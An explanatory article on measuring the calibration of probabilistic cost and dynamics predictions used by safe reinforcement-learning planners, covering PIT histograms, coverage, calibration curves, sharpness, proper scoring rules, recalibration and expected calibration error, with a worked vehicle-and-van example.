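# Measuring the calibration of probabilistic cost and dynamics predictions

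## What does it mean for a cost or dynamics prediction to be calibrated?

Probabilistic predictions are calibrated when the predicted events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a weather service forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. Meteorologists and econometricians developed much of the methodology for checking this. The same check applies to a robot or vehicle that predicts the consequences of its actions and acts on those predictions, where a badly wrong probability can lead to a collision.

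### An agent that plans under a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning an agent (a program that controls, say, a vehicle) learns by acting. At each step it observes a state, such as its position and speed and the objects around it, and chooses an action, such as braking. Its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or hazard, and sets a limit on it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, work with a common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process: find the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected total reward while expected total cost stays within a budget $d$,

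$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Because cost has its own budget, the agent cannot offset a collision by arriving early.

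A limit on expected cost still allows individual episodes with high costs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that should keep an industrial process below a maximum temperature. The constraint limits the average cost over many episodes, so the process can still overheat in a single episode. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) compare two roads to the same goal, the first of which has a lower average cost but a longer tail of very high-cost trips. An agent with a limit on average cost prefers the first road, even though that road is more likely to produce a cost above 10, which might represent a catastrophe. Jung and colleagues therefore require that the probability of total cost exceeding the threshold be at most $\varepsilon$.

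An agent does not know in advance how its environment will respond, so a model-based agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and a cost model, and uses them to test candidate actions before it acts. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a typical planner. It considers only action sequences whose predicted cumulative cost stays below a threshold, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, executes the first action and plans again. Because the constraint applies to predicted cost, the actual cost can still exceed the threshold if the models underestimate it.

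### Predictive distributions, quantiles and intervals

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution over the next state, the reward and the safety cost, given the current state and action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a learned world model's output this way in their safety survey, *Towards Safe World Models*.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a parked van. Given the vehicle's current state and a candidate action, light braking, a model predicts the gap to the van one step later. The prediction is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 4.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Its cumulative distribution function, $F(y)$, gives the predicted probability that the gap will be $y$ or less. Here $F(3) \approx 0.023$, so the predicted probability of a gap of 3 metres or less is about 2.3 per cent. The $p$-quantile, $F^{-1}(p)$, is the value of $y$ for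 which this probability is $p$. The 0.05-quantile is 3.18 metres and the 0.95-quantile is 4.82 metres, and the range between them is a 90 per cent prediction interval.

The spread of a predictive distribution can come from noise in the world or from a lack of data about states like the present one. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* that ordinary calibration concerns only the total spread.

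A full dynamics model predicts many numbers at once, but quantiles are defined for a single ordered quantity. A tester can test each component of the state separately, or test a number computed from them, such as the gap or the cost. A model may be calibrated for the vehicle's forward position and its sideways position but miscalibrated for its distance to the van, because the distribution of that distance also depends on how the two position errors are related.

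### Calibration on average

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a model is calibrated. If the gap turns out to be 3.1 metres, the model had assigned a chance of about 4 per cent to a gap that small or smaller, but events with a 4 per cent chance do happen. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the general problem, which is that we observe only the single value drawn from each outcome's true distribution, never the distribution itself. A test of calibration therefore has to pool many predictions.

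Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for a learned dynamics model by means of quantiles. Write $X$ for the state and action, $F_X$ for the distribution that the model states for them, and $Y$ for what then happens. The model is calibrated on average if

$$P\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

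Suppose a model makes ten thousand predictions, some on open road and some in traffic, each with its own 0.05-quantile. If the model is calibrated on average, about five hundred outcomes should fall at or below their predicted 0.05-quantiles, about five thousand should fall at or below their predicted medians, and the corresponding proportion should hold at every other level. The probability $P$ is taken over the cases as well as the outcomes, so average calibration is always relative to some population of states and actions, in practice those that a particular policy visited.

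The coverage of a prediction interval follows by subtraction. If 95 per cent of outcomes fall at or below the upper end and 5 per cent fall at or below the lower end, 90 per cent fall between them. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) note in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that this works for all intervals bounded by quantiles, so average calibration gives each interval its stated coverage.

The probability integral transform (PIT) combines the conditions above into one. A PIT value is the predicted cumulative probability at the value that occurred, $Z = F_X(Y)$. If the gap in the example turns out to be 3.5 metres, $Z$ is 0.16. When $F_X$ is continuous and strictly increasing, the outcome is at or below the $p$-quantile exactly when $Z \le p$, so the calibration condition becomes $P(Z \le p) = p$ for every $p$. This means that $Z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a model is calibrated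 on average if and only if its PIT values are uniform. Because every PIT value is a probability, a tester can pool predictions about a 4-metre gap and a 40-metre gap.

Costs need an adjustment. In many tasks most steps cost nothing, so the predictive distribution has a lump of probability at zero and $F_X$ jumps there. With such a jump $F_X(Y)$ cannot be uniform, even for a perfect model. The usual remedy spreads the lump out at random: if the model gives zero cost a probability of 0.9 and the cost is indeed zero, the tester draws $Z$ uniformly between 0 and 0.9. In general,

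$$Z = F_X(Y^-) + U\,\big(F_X(Y) - F_X(Y^-)\big),$$

where $F_X(Y^-)$ is the stated probability of a value strictly below $Y$ and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For distributions with jumps the quantile condition loosens into a pair of inequalities, and Resin and colleagues show that a uniform PIT implies it but not the reverse. They also record a useful special case. If the cost has only two possible values, say collision or no collision, a uniform PIT guarantees more than it does for a continuous quantity: among all cases where the model states a 10 per cent risk, collisions occur in 10 per cent, and so on for every other stated risk.

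### Conditional calibration, and the word "marginal"

Conditional calibration requires the same match within each state rather than over the pool: $P(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p) \mid X = x) = p$ for every level $p$ and every state and action $x$. The condition can also use less than the full state, for instance only whether the road is wet. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) expresses all these versions as the requirement that the PIT be uniform given the chosen information. Conditioning on no information gives average calibration, and conditioning on the full state and action requires the model to predict the true distribution everywhere. Conditional calibration is stronger than average calibration because a model that is calibrated in every state is also calibrated over the pool, whereas a model calibrated over the pool can have errors that cancel between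 states. A safe planner depends most on predictions in the dangerous states, meaning rare states, recognisable before the outcome, in which a violation is likely.

The names in the literature are a trap. Machine-learning authors often call the average property marginal calibration, and statisticians call it probabilistic calibration. Gneiting and colleagues use "marginal calibration" for something else, namely that the average of the predicted distributions equals the overall distribution of outcomes:

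$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_X(y)\big] = P(Y \le y) \quad \text{for every value } y.$$

For the vehicle, this means that the average predicted probability of a gap under 3 metres must equal the fraction of steps on which the gap is under 3 metres. This condition uses a fixed threshold in metres, whereas the PIT condition uses a fixed probability level, so its threshold in metres varies from case to case.

Neither property implies the other, as *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) also notes in its review of the terms. Gneiting and colleagues prove this with artificial forecasters. In one example, the mean of the outcome is a number $\mu$, drawn afresh each time from a standard normal distribution, and the forecaster gets its sign wrong and states a mean of $-\mu$. The average of these forecasts is exactly the overall distribution of outcomes, so the forecaster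 is marginally calibrated in their sense. But its PIT values are far from uniform, because the outcome lands in the tail of the forecast whenever $\mu$ is large in magnitude. Another of their forecasters has uniform PIT values but is not marginally calibrated. Resin and colleagues point to work on classification that uses "marginal calibration" for yet another property. From here on, "average calibration" means the quantile property with its uniform PIT, and "marginal calibration" keeps Gneiting's meaning.

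### From a cost quantile to a permitted action

A planner can use quantiles to limit the probability of a violation. Jung and colleagues use the fact that total cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when its $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile is no greater than $d$, and *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same constraint. The rule also works for a single step, where a planner that tolerates a 5 per cent chance of violation permits an action if the 0.95-quantile of the predicted cost is within the limit.

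Let the vehicle's cost be the number of metres by which the gap falls short of 5, with a limit of 2, so that a violation means a gap under 3 metres. High costs correspond to small gaps, so the 0.95-quantile of cost is $5 - 3.18 = 1.82$. This is below the limit, so the planner permits light braking. Suppose that the model has the mean right but that the true standard deviation in this state is 1.0 metre, not 0.5. The true 0.95-quantile of cost is then about 2.6, which is over the limit, and the model's 95th percentile, 1.82, is really the 79th. Although the planner followed its rule correctly, the gap in states like this one will fall under 3 metres about 16 per cent of the time, compared with the 2.3 per cent the model predicts and the 5 per cent the planner allows.

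*Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) turns a limit on collision probability into a boundary around the obstacle, whose size depends on the stated uncertainty about the obstacle's position. Cutting the stated covariance (the spread, in squared units) to a tenth lets the robot come within 0.86 metres of the obstacle instead of 1.72. This gives the robot more room to move if the smaller covariance is accurate, but makes it react late if the predictor is overconfident.

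Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, study a robot that moves among pedestrians and whose planner rejects any candidate trajectory with too high a predicted collision probability. They describe the same failure, in which overconfident predictions yield trajectories that formally satisfy the constraint but are unsafe in execution. The opposite error is also common. They report that in several earlier planners of this kind, collisions were often much rarer than the limit allowed. Such caution can leave the robot with no acceptable path, so that it freezes. Too much predicted uncertainty can also make the planner less safe. If the prediction is spread thinly enough over space, the predicted collision probability at any one place can drop below the threshold, and the planner then accepts a path it should have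 rejected.

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, uses a pessimistic cost estimate instead of a quantile. It adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and switches to a conservative fallback policy when the sum reaches the budget. The pessimism comes from a penalty proportional to the model's stated uncertainty about the dynamics, so understated uncertainty again makes the cost look too low. Their safety proof assumes a model that is "well-calibrated" in a different sense, namely that with high probability the true dynamics function lies inside the model's confidence band at every state and action at once. Uniform PIT values do not establish that. For practical use, Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the model's stated probabilities using held-out data. The method they cite, which Malik and colleagues apply to dynamics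 models, makes a single correction for all states. This is enough for calibration on average but not for the condition in the proof.

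## How are coverage, calibration curves and sharpness measured?

The standard tests of average calibration all start from the probability integral transform (PIT) values of transitions not used to fit the model. A transition is one recorded step, with its state, action, next state and cost.

1. Set some transitions aside before training, preferably whole episodes, since neighbouring steps of one episode are near copies of each other. Recalibration needs a further set of its own. Malik and colleagues advise testing on data separate from both the training set and the calibration set, because such data can reveal overfitting.
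2. Choose one ordered quantity, such as the gap to the van or the cost. For each held-out transition $i$, compute the PIT value $Z_i = F_i(y_i)$.
3. Draw a histogram of the $Z_i$.
4. Count how many outcomes fall inside their 90 per cent intervals.
5. For a range of levels $p$, plot the fraction of the $Z_i$ at or below $p$ against $p$.
6. Sum the squared gaps between those fractions and the levels into one number.

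### Reading a PIT histogram

With 1,000 held-out transitions and ten equal bins, a calibrated model puts about 100 PIT values in each bin. If the transitions are independent, each bin's count has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so counts of 90 or 112 are unremarkable. Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bins are generally adequate.

A U-shaped histogram usually means that the predictive distributions are too narrow. In the van example, the model's predicted standard deviation for the gap was 0.5 metres, but the true value was 1.0. Over 1,000 such predictions, about 260 PIT values would fall in each of the two outermost bins and only about 50 in each of the two middle ones. A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide, so outcomes rarely fall in their tails.

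A sloping histogram indicates bias. If more values fall in the bins near 1, outcomes tend to be higher than predicted. This is the dangerous direction for a cost, because the model underestimates the harm. For the gap to the van, too many values near 0 are dangerous, because the vehicle ends up closer than the model predicted.

These readings can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues say only that a U shape "often" corresponds to narrow distributions, and one of their artificial forecasters shows why. It states the correct spread, but its mean is one standard deviation too high half the time and one too low the other half. These errors cancel on average but push outcomes into both tails, so the middle of the histogram falls to about 60 per cent of the height it would have if the histogram were flat. Widening all of this forecaster's predictions would leave the errors in their means uncorrected.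 Formal tests of uniformity exist, but dependence between the PIT values often makes them hard to apply.

### Coverage and its sampling error

Coverage is a proportion, so its sampling error comes from the binomial formula. If each of $n$ independent outcomes has probability $p$ of falling inside its interval, the standard error of the observed fraction is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

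For 90 per cent intervals and 1,000 outcomes, the standard error is 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. If 870 outcomes fall inside their intervals, coverage is 3 points too low, which is about 3.2 standard errors. A calibrated model would fall that far short only about once in a thousand tests. With 100 outcomes and 87 inside, the same shortfall would be one standard error and almost no evidence of miscalibration. Errors at consecutive steps of an episode tend to be positively correlated, which makes the real standard error larger than these calculations give.

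Even a perfect forecaster's measured coverage differs from the nominal level by chance. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a forecaster who always stated the true distribution covered 51.2 per cent of 10,000 outcomes with its 50 per cent intervals, which is 2.4 standard errors too high. A tester who checks many levels, or many components of the state, should expect a few deviations this large.

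Coverage at one level can also look right while the distribution has the wrong shape. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead, using 5,136 forecasts for a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. A standard autoregressive model, which predicts the wind from its own recent values, covered 90.4 per cent of outcomes with its 90 per cent intervals. This was the closest of the three, so the model would have seemed the best calibrated if only those intervals were checked. But its 50 per cent intervals covered 55.6 per cent of outcomes, and its PIT histogram had a hump.

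### Why costs need one-sided coverage

A calibrated model's two-sided 90 per cent interval should miss 5 per cent of outcomes on each side. Counting the outcomes inside the interval does not check that split. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 costs fall inside and the other 100 all lie above the upper end. Coverage is exactly 90 per cent, but the cost exceeds its predicted 0.95-quantile 10 per cent of the time. A planner that permits an action when this quantile is within the limit would accept up to twice the intended risk. The one-sided count reveals the problem, because only 900 costs are at or below the 0.95-quantile when 950 are expected, a shortfall of more than seven standard errors.

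This failure is likely for costs because most steps have zero cost. Whenever the model gives zero cost a probability of at least 5 per cent, its 0.05-quantile is zero, and no cost can fall below that. Every miss is then above the interval, so a calibrated model's "90 per cent" interval should cover at least 95 per cent of outcomes. A tester who accepts 90 per cent coverage here is approving an upper quantile that costs exceed at least twice as often as stated.

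One-sided counts can also mislead when the model gives zero cost a high probability. If that probability is 0.99, the 0.95-quantile is zero, and the cost is at or below it 99 per cent of the time even under a perfect model. Enough of these steps will lift the pooled fraction above 95 per cent. Counting randomised PIT values instead avoids this problem, because the fraction of them at or below 0.95 has an exact target of 95 per cent.

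### The calibration curve and the calibration loss

A calibration curve repeats the one-sided count at many levels. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, choose levels $p_1 < \dots < p_m$, compute the observed frequency at each,

$$\hat p_j = \frac{\#\{i : Z_i \le p_j\}}{n},$$

and plot $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve runs above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels, since too many outcomes fall in both tails. If the model has the right spread but is biased, the curve stays on one side. For a cost, a curve below the diagonal means that costs exceed their stated quantiles too often.

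Kuleshov and colleagues condense the curve into a calibration loss,

$$\text{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2,$$

with all weights $w_j$ equal to 1 in their experiments. Take three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and suppose the observed frequencies are 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. The loss is $0.06^2 + 0 + 0.06^2 = 0.0072$.

If the model's predictions are Gaussian with the right mean, the same three frequencies also show how overconfident it is. The stated 0.9-quantile lies 1.28 stated standard deviations above the mean. Outcomes fall below it 84 per cent of the time, which in a normal distribution puts it 0.99 true standard deviations above the mean. The stated standard deviation is therefore $0.99/1.28 \approx 0.78$ of the true one. This assumes the ratio is the same in every state. A mixture of states, some with far too little stated spread and some with too much, could produce the same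 three frequencies.

The loss is a convenient number, but it is hard to interpret without the curve beside it. Because it squares the gaps, it has no sign: observed frequencies of 0.04, 0.50 and 0.96 also give 0.0072, and they belong to a model that is too cautious. It also grows with the number of levels. The Gaussian model above, tested at the nine levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, has a loss of about 0.018. Two published losses are therefore comparable only if both testers used the same levels. Utpala and Rai (2020), in *Quantile Regularization*, define the error as an integral over all levels instead,

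$$\int_0^1 \big(P(Z \le p) - p\big)^2\,dp,$$

which an average over equally spaced levels approximates. For the Gaussian model it is about 0.002.

Sampling noise adds to the loss as well. For a perfectly calibrated model and independent outcomes, the expected loss is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)/n$. At the three levels above this is 0.0004 for 1,000 transitions, so a loss of 0.0072 is clear evidence of miscalibration. For 50 transitions it is 0.0086, and a perfect model would on average do worse than 0.0072. (Errors computed from binned predictions have a related problem.)

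Kuleshov and colleagues also suggest weighting each quantile level in proportion to the number of outcomes below it, so that levels with few outcomes below them count for less. This gives low levels very little weight, so it would be a poor choice for testing predictions of the gap to the van, where the collisions are in the low quantiles.

### Sharpness, and a calibrated forecaster of no use

None of these tests measures whether the predictions are informative. A forecaster that ignores the state and the action and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, $F(y) = P(Y \le y)$, has uniform PIT values, because applying a continuous variable's own distribution function to it gives a uniform variable. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast, and Kuleshov and colleagues use it to show that calibration alone is not enough.

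Such a model would predict the same distribution of gaps whether the vehicle brakes or accelerates, and whether the road is empty or a van is parked ahead. Its 0.95-quantile of cost would be the same for every action, so the planner would permit either every action or none.

Sharpness measures what this forecaster lacks. It is a property of the predictions only, and the usual measure is the mean width of a central interval,

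$$\bar w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(F_i^{-1}(0.95) - F_i^{-1}(0.05)\Big).$$

Gneiting and colleagues compared the climatological forecaster with the ideal one in a simulation where the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that varies from case to case. The two forecasters' 90 per cent intervals had nearly the same coverage, at 90.7 per cent of outcomes for the climatological forecaster and 90.0 per cent for the ideal one, so coverage did not distinguish them. The difference showed in the interval widths, which were 4.65 for the climatological forecaster and 3.29 for the ideal one.

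Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness by the mean variance of the predictions. A few very wide predictions can dominate this mean. When widths differ a lot between states, as they should in driving, Gneiting and colleagues recommend a box plot of the widths rather than a single average.

Their rule is to maximise the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Among models that pass the calibration tests, the tester prefers the one with the narrowest intervals. Calibration is tested first because choosing by width alone would favour overconfident models, whose intervals are too narrow.

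In the wind study, a method that switched between weather regimes had 90 per cent intervals with an average width of 5.31 metres per second, against 6.55 for the autoregressive model and 7.51 for a simple method based on the latest observation. Its coverage was 88.4 per cent, so its intervals were sharper partly because they were slightly too narrow. But if the errors were roughly normal, widening the intervals by about 5 per cent would bring coverage up to 90 per cent and still leave them by far the narrowest.

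Average calibration is a weaker constraint than the rule seems to require. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that are calibrated on average but have narrower distributions, on average, than the true ones. As an example of their construction, suppose the true standard deviation of the gap is 1 metre in half the states and 0.1 metres in the other half. A model can predict standard deviations of about 0.74 metres in the noisy states and 0.25 metres in the quiet ones and still have exactly uniform PIT values, if its distributions have suitable shapes. Its average variance is 40 per cent below the true average. A tester who maximised sharpness subject to a uniform PIT would prefer this model to one that predicts the true distributions, although this model is overconfident in the states where the gap is hard to predict.

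### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(F, y)$ to a prediction $F$ when $y$ occurs, and so measures calibration and sharpness together. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if, whatever the true distribution $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G, Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F, Y) \quad \text{for every } F.$$

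A forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other distribution gives a higher expected penalty. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

The pinball loss, or check score, tests a single quantile. For a stated $\tau$-quantile $q$,

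$$\rho_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the pinball loss is 0.95 for a cost one unit above the stated quantile $q$ and 0.05 for a cost one unit below it. As $q$ increases, the expected loss changes at the rate $G(q) - \tau$, where $G$ is the true distribution function. This rate is zero exactly when $q$ is the true $\tau$-quantile. The loss is proper but not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same 0.95-quantile receive the same score at that level.

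*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) proposes assessing calibration by averaging the pinball loss over many quantiles. This average rewards informative predictions as well as calibrated ones, so a low value does not show that the stated probabilities are right.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

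$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The first form compares the predicted distribution function with a step at the outcome. The second is handy for dynamics models that produce samples instead of a formula. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, metres for the gap, and for a prediction of a single value it reduces to the absolute error. It equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels $\tau$. It also needs no density, so it works for a cost with a lump of probability at zero.

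Many models are trained to minimize the logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the predicted density and $y$ is the outcome. The score is very large when the outcome falls where the density is tiny, so it is sensitive to overconfidence, but a handful of outliers can dominate the average.

For intervals there is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend because it takes account of width as well as coverage. For a central $(1-\alpha)$ interval from $l$ to $u$,

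$$S_\alpha(l, u; y) = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The interval score is the interval's width plus, for a 90 per cent interval, 20 times the distance of any miss, so lower scores are better. If the gap to the van is 2.9 metres, the overconfident interval from 3.18 to 4.82 scores $1.64 + 20 \times 0.28 = 7.24$. The correct interval, from 2.36 to 5.64, contains the outcome and scores 3.28. The interval score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so a tester who cares only about the upper end of a cost interval can use the upper pinball loss alone.

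Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. In the van example, halving the stated spread raises the expected CRPS of the gap by 8 per cent, from 0.56 to 0.61 metres, but raises the expected pinball loss of the 0.05-quantile by about 50 per cent. That quantile determines whether the planner permits braking. The CRPS rises less because it averages over all quantiles, most of which are far from the limit.

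### How a score divides

The expected value of a proper score splits into three parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel write as

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(F, Y) = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the extra penalty for stating $F$ instead of the actual distribution of outcomes among all cases that received the forecast $F$. Discrimination, the informative part of the forecast, is how much better those actual distributions score than the overall distribution of outcomes across all cases. Uncertainty is the expected score of that overall distribution. It reflects how hard the task is, and no forecaster can change it.

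Coverage, calibration curves and sharpness all have exact values in the setting simulated above. The last row of the table adds a forecaster with the right mean and half the true spread.

| Stated distribution | Coverage of 90% interval | Width | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 90% | 3.29 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Overall distribution | 90% | 4.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
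| Right mean, half the spread | 59% | 1.64 | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.610 |

The overconfident forecaster's 90 per cent intervals miss 41 per cent of outcomes, but its CRPS is still far better than that of the calibrated climatological forecaster, because knowing the mean improves the score more than the wrong spread worsens it. A good score therefore cannot replace a calibration test when a planner relies on the stated probabilities. Malik and colleagues likewise argue that two models with equal scores can differ in their mix of calibration and sharpness, and that being calibrated is much better for planning than being sharp.

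Malik and colleagues describe the split as calibration plus sharpness plus a constant. This shorthand is common but imprecise, because interval width is not in the formula. Kuleshov and Deshpande acknowledge that the variance of the predictions is normally not a component of a proper score. The miscalibration term is also stricter than requiring a uniform PIT. It compares the stated and actual distributions separately for each forecast, so errors that cancel out across forecasts still count.

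Scores also depend on the test cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, since some situations are easier to predict than others. The scores of two dynamics models are therefore not directly comparable if each model is scored on the driving of its own policy. Meteorologists often rescale a score so that the climatological forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, but Gneiting and Raftery note that such "skill scores" are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

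### Recalibration

If the curve is off the diagonal, the tester can use it to correct the model. The method of Kuleshov and colleagues works on a separate calibration set:

1. Compute the PIT value $Z_i$ of every transition in the set.
2. For each $Z_i$, compute the fraction of all PIT values at or below it.
3. Fit a non-decreasing function $R$ from the PIT values to these fractions. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error.
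4. Replace every predicted distribution function $F$ with $R(F(y))$.

The function $R$ is the calibration curve, used to relabel the model's quantiles. In the three-level example $R(0.9) = 0.84$, so the model's old 0.9-quantile becomes its new 0.84-quantile. The new 0.9-quantile is the old quantile at the level that $R$ maps to 0.9. With Gaussian predictions this level is about 0.95, and the new 0.95-quantile is the old 0.983-quantile. Recalibration widens an overconfident model's intervals, which were too narrow, and makes its predictions less sharp.

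The fit is weakest in the tails. Utpala and Rai observe that the fractions in step 2 already increase with the PIT values, so isotonic regression fits them exactly, without smoothing. With 100 calibration transitions, about five points determine the fit above the 0.95 level. The largest PIT value always has the fraction 1. If that value is 0.98, the recalibrated model gives zero probability to anything beyond the old 0.98-quantile, which is undesirable in a model of collision costs.

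Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight standard regression datasets with 194 to 8,192 examples each. For a neural network, the calibration loss fell on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two, from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083. They fitted $R$ on the training data because they had seen no significant overfitting, although they recommend using a separate set. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data, so a correction fitted to the training data can be too weak.

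Utpala and Rai avoid the need for the second dataset by penalising non-uniform PIT values during training. This lowered a neural network's calibration error on concrete strength from 59 to 35 per cent on their scale, but slightly raised the error in its mean prediction, from 8.61 to 8.98.

Recalibration cannot repair errors confined to particular states, because the only input to $R$ is a probability level. It maps 0.95 to 0.983 both on an empty road and behind a parked van. Kuleshov and Deshpande propose a more flexible correction that also takes features of the forecast as input, such as its stated variance. In their illustration, it widens the wide intervals and leaves the narrow ones unchanged. Two states with the same forecast still get the same correction, even if the model is right in one and badly wrong in the other.

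## What does expected calibration error measure, and how do its bins distort it?

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Machine-learning papers report it more often than any other calibration measure, but they use the name for three quantities with different formulas.

### Three quantities under one name

The original form concerns a yes-or-no event, such as "the cost exceeds the limit". Let $f(X)$ be the stated probability of the event, and let $Y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Then

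$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f(X) - P(Y=1 \mid f(X))\,\big|.$$

Suppose a model predicts a violation risk of 10 per cent on half of all steps and 2 per cent on the other half, and violations follow 16 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. Its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.03$. ECE groups steps by predicted risk, so it pools very different states that have the same prediction.

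Most models never state exactly the same probability twice. Testers therefore sort the $n$ cases into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by stated probability and compare averages within each bin:

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\big|,$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the mean stated probability in bin $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the fraction of its cases in which the event happened. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in the binned version as "estimated", because it is not an expectation. Below, "true ECE" means the first formula and "measured ECE" the second. Some authors square the gaps before averaging, and some of those then take the square root. Most of the experiments come from image classification, where the event is that the model's top guess is correct.

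In regression, ECE often means the average gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. It uses the same observed frequencies $\hat p_j$ as the calibration loss, but averages the absolute gaps instead of summing their squares:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{quantile}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|p_j - \hat p_j|.$$

For the three-level example in the previous section, with observed frequencies of 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84, the quantile ECE is 0.04. This measure has no bins. Every level uses all the cases, so adding levels does not make the estimate noisier. However, it detects only failures of average calibration. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) shows how weak a requirement average calibration can be. In its example, the outcome always has a standard normal distribution, while the forecaster states a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped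 with very heavy tails) whose width it draws at random each time. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so the forecaster's PIT values are exactly uniform. Its true quantile ECE is therefore zero, although its stated widths are unrelated to the outcome.

Levi and colleagues, three of whom worked at General Motors, proposed a different measure, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). The tester sorts the cases by predicted standard deviation $\sigma_i$, cuts them into $K$ bins of equal size, and compares the predicted and actual size of the errors in each:

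$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|\text{RMV}_k - \text{RMSE}_k|}{\text{RMV}_k}, \qquad \text{RMV}_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|B_k|}\textstyle\sum_{i\in B_k}\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMSE}_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|B_k|}\textstyle\sum_{i\in B_k}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}.$$

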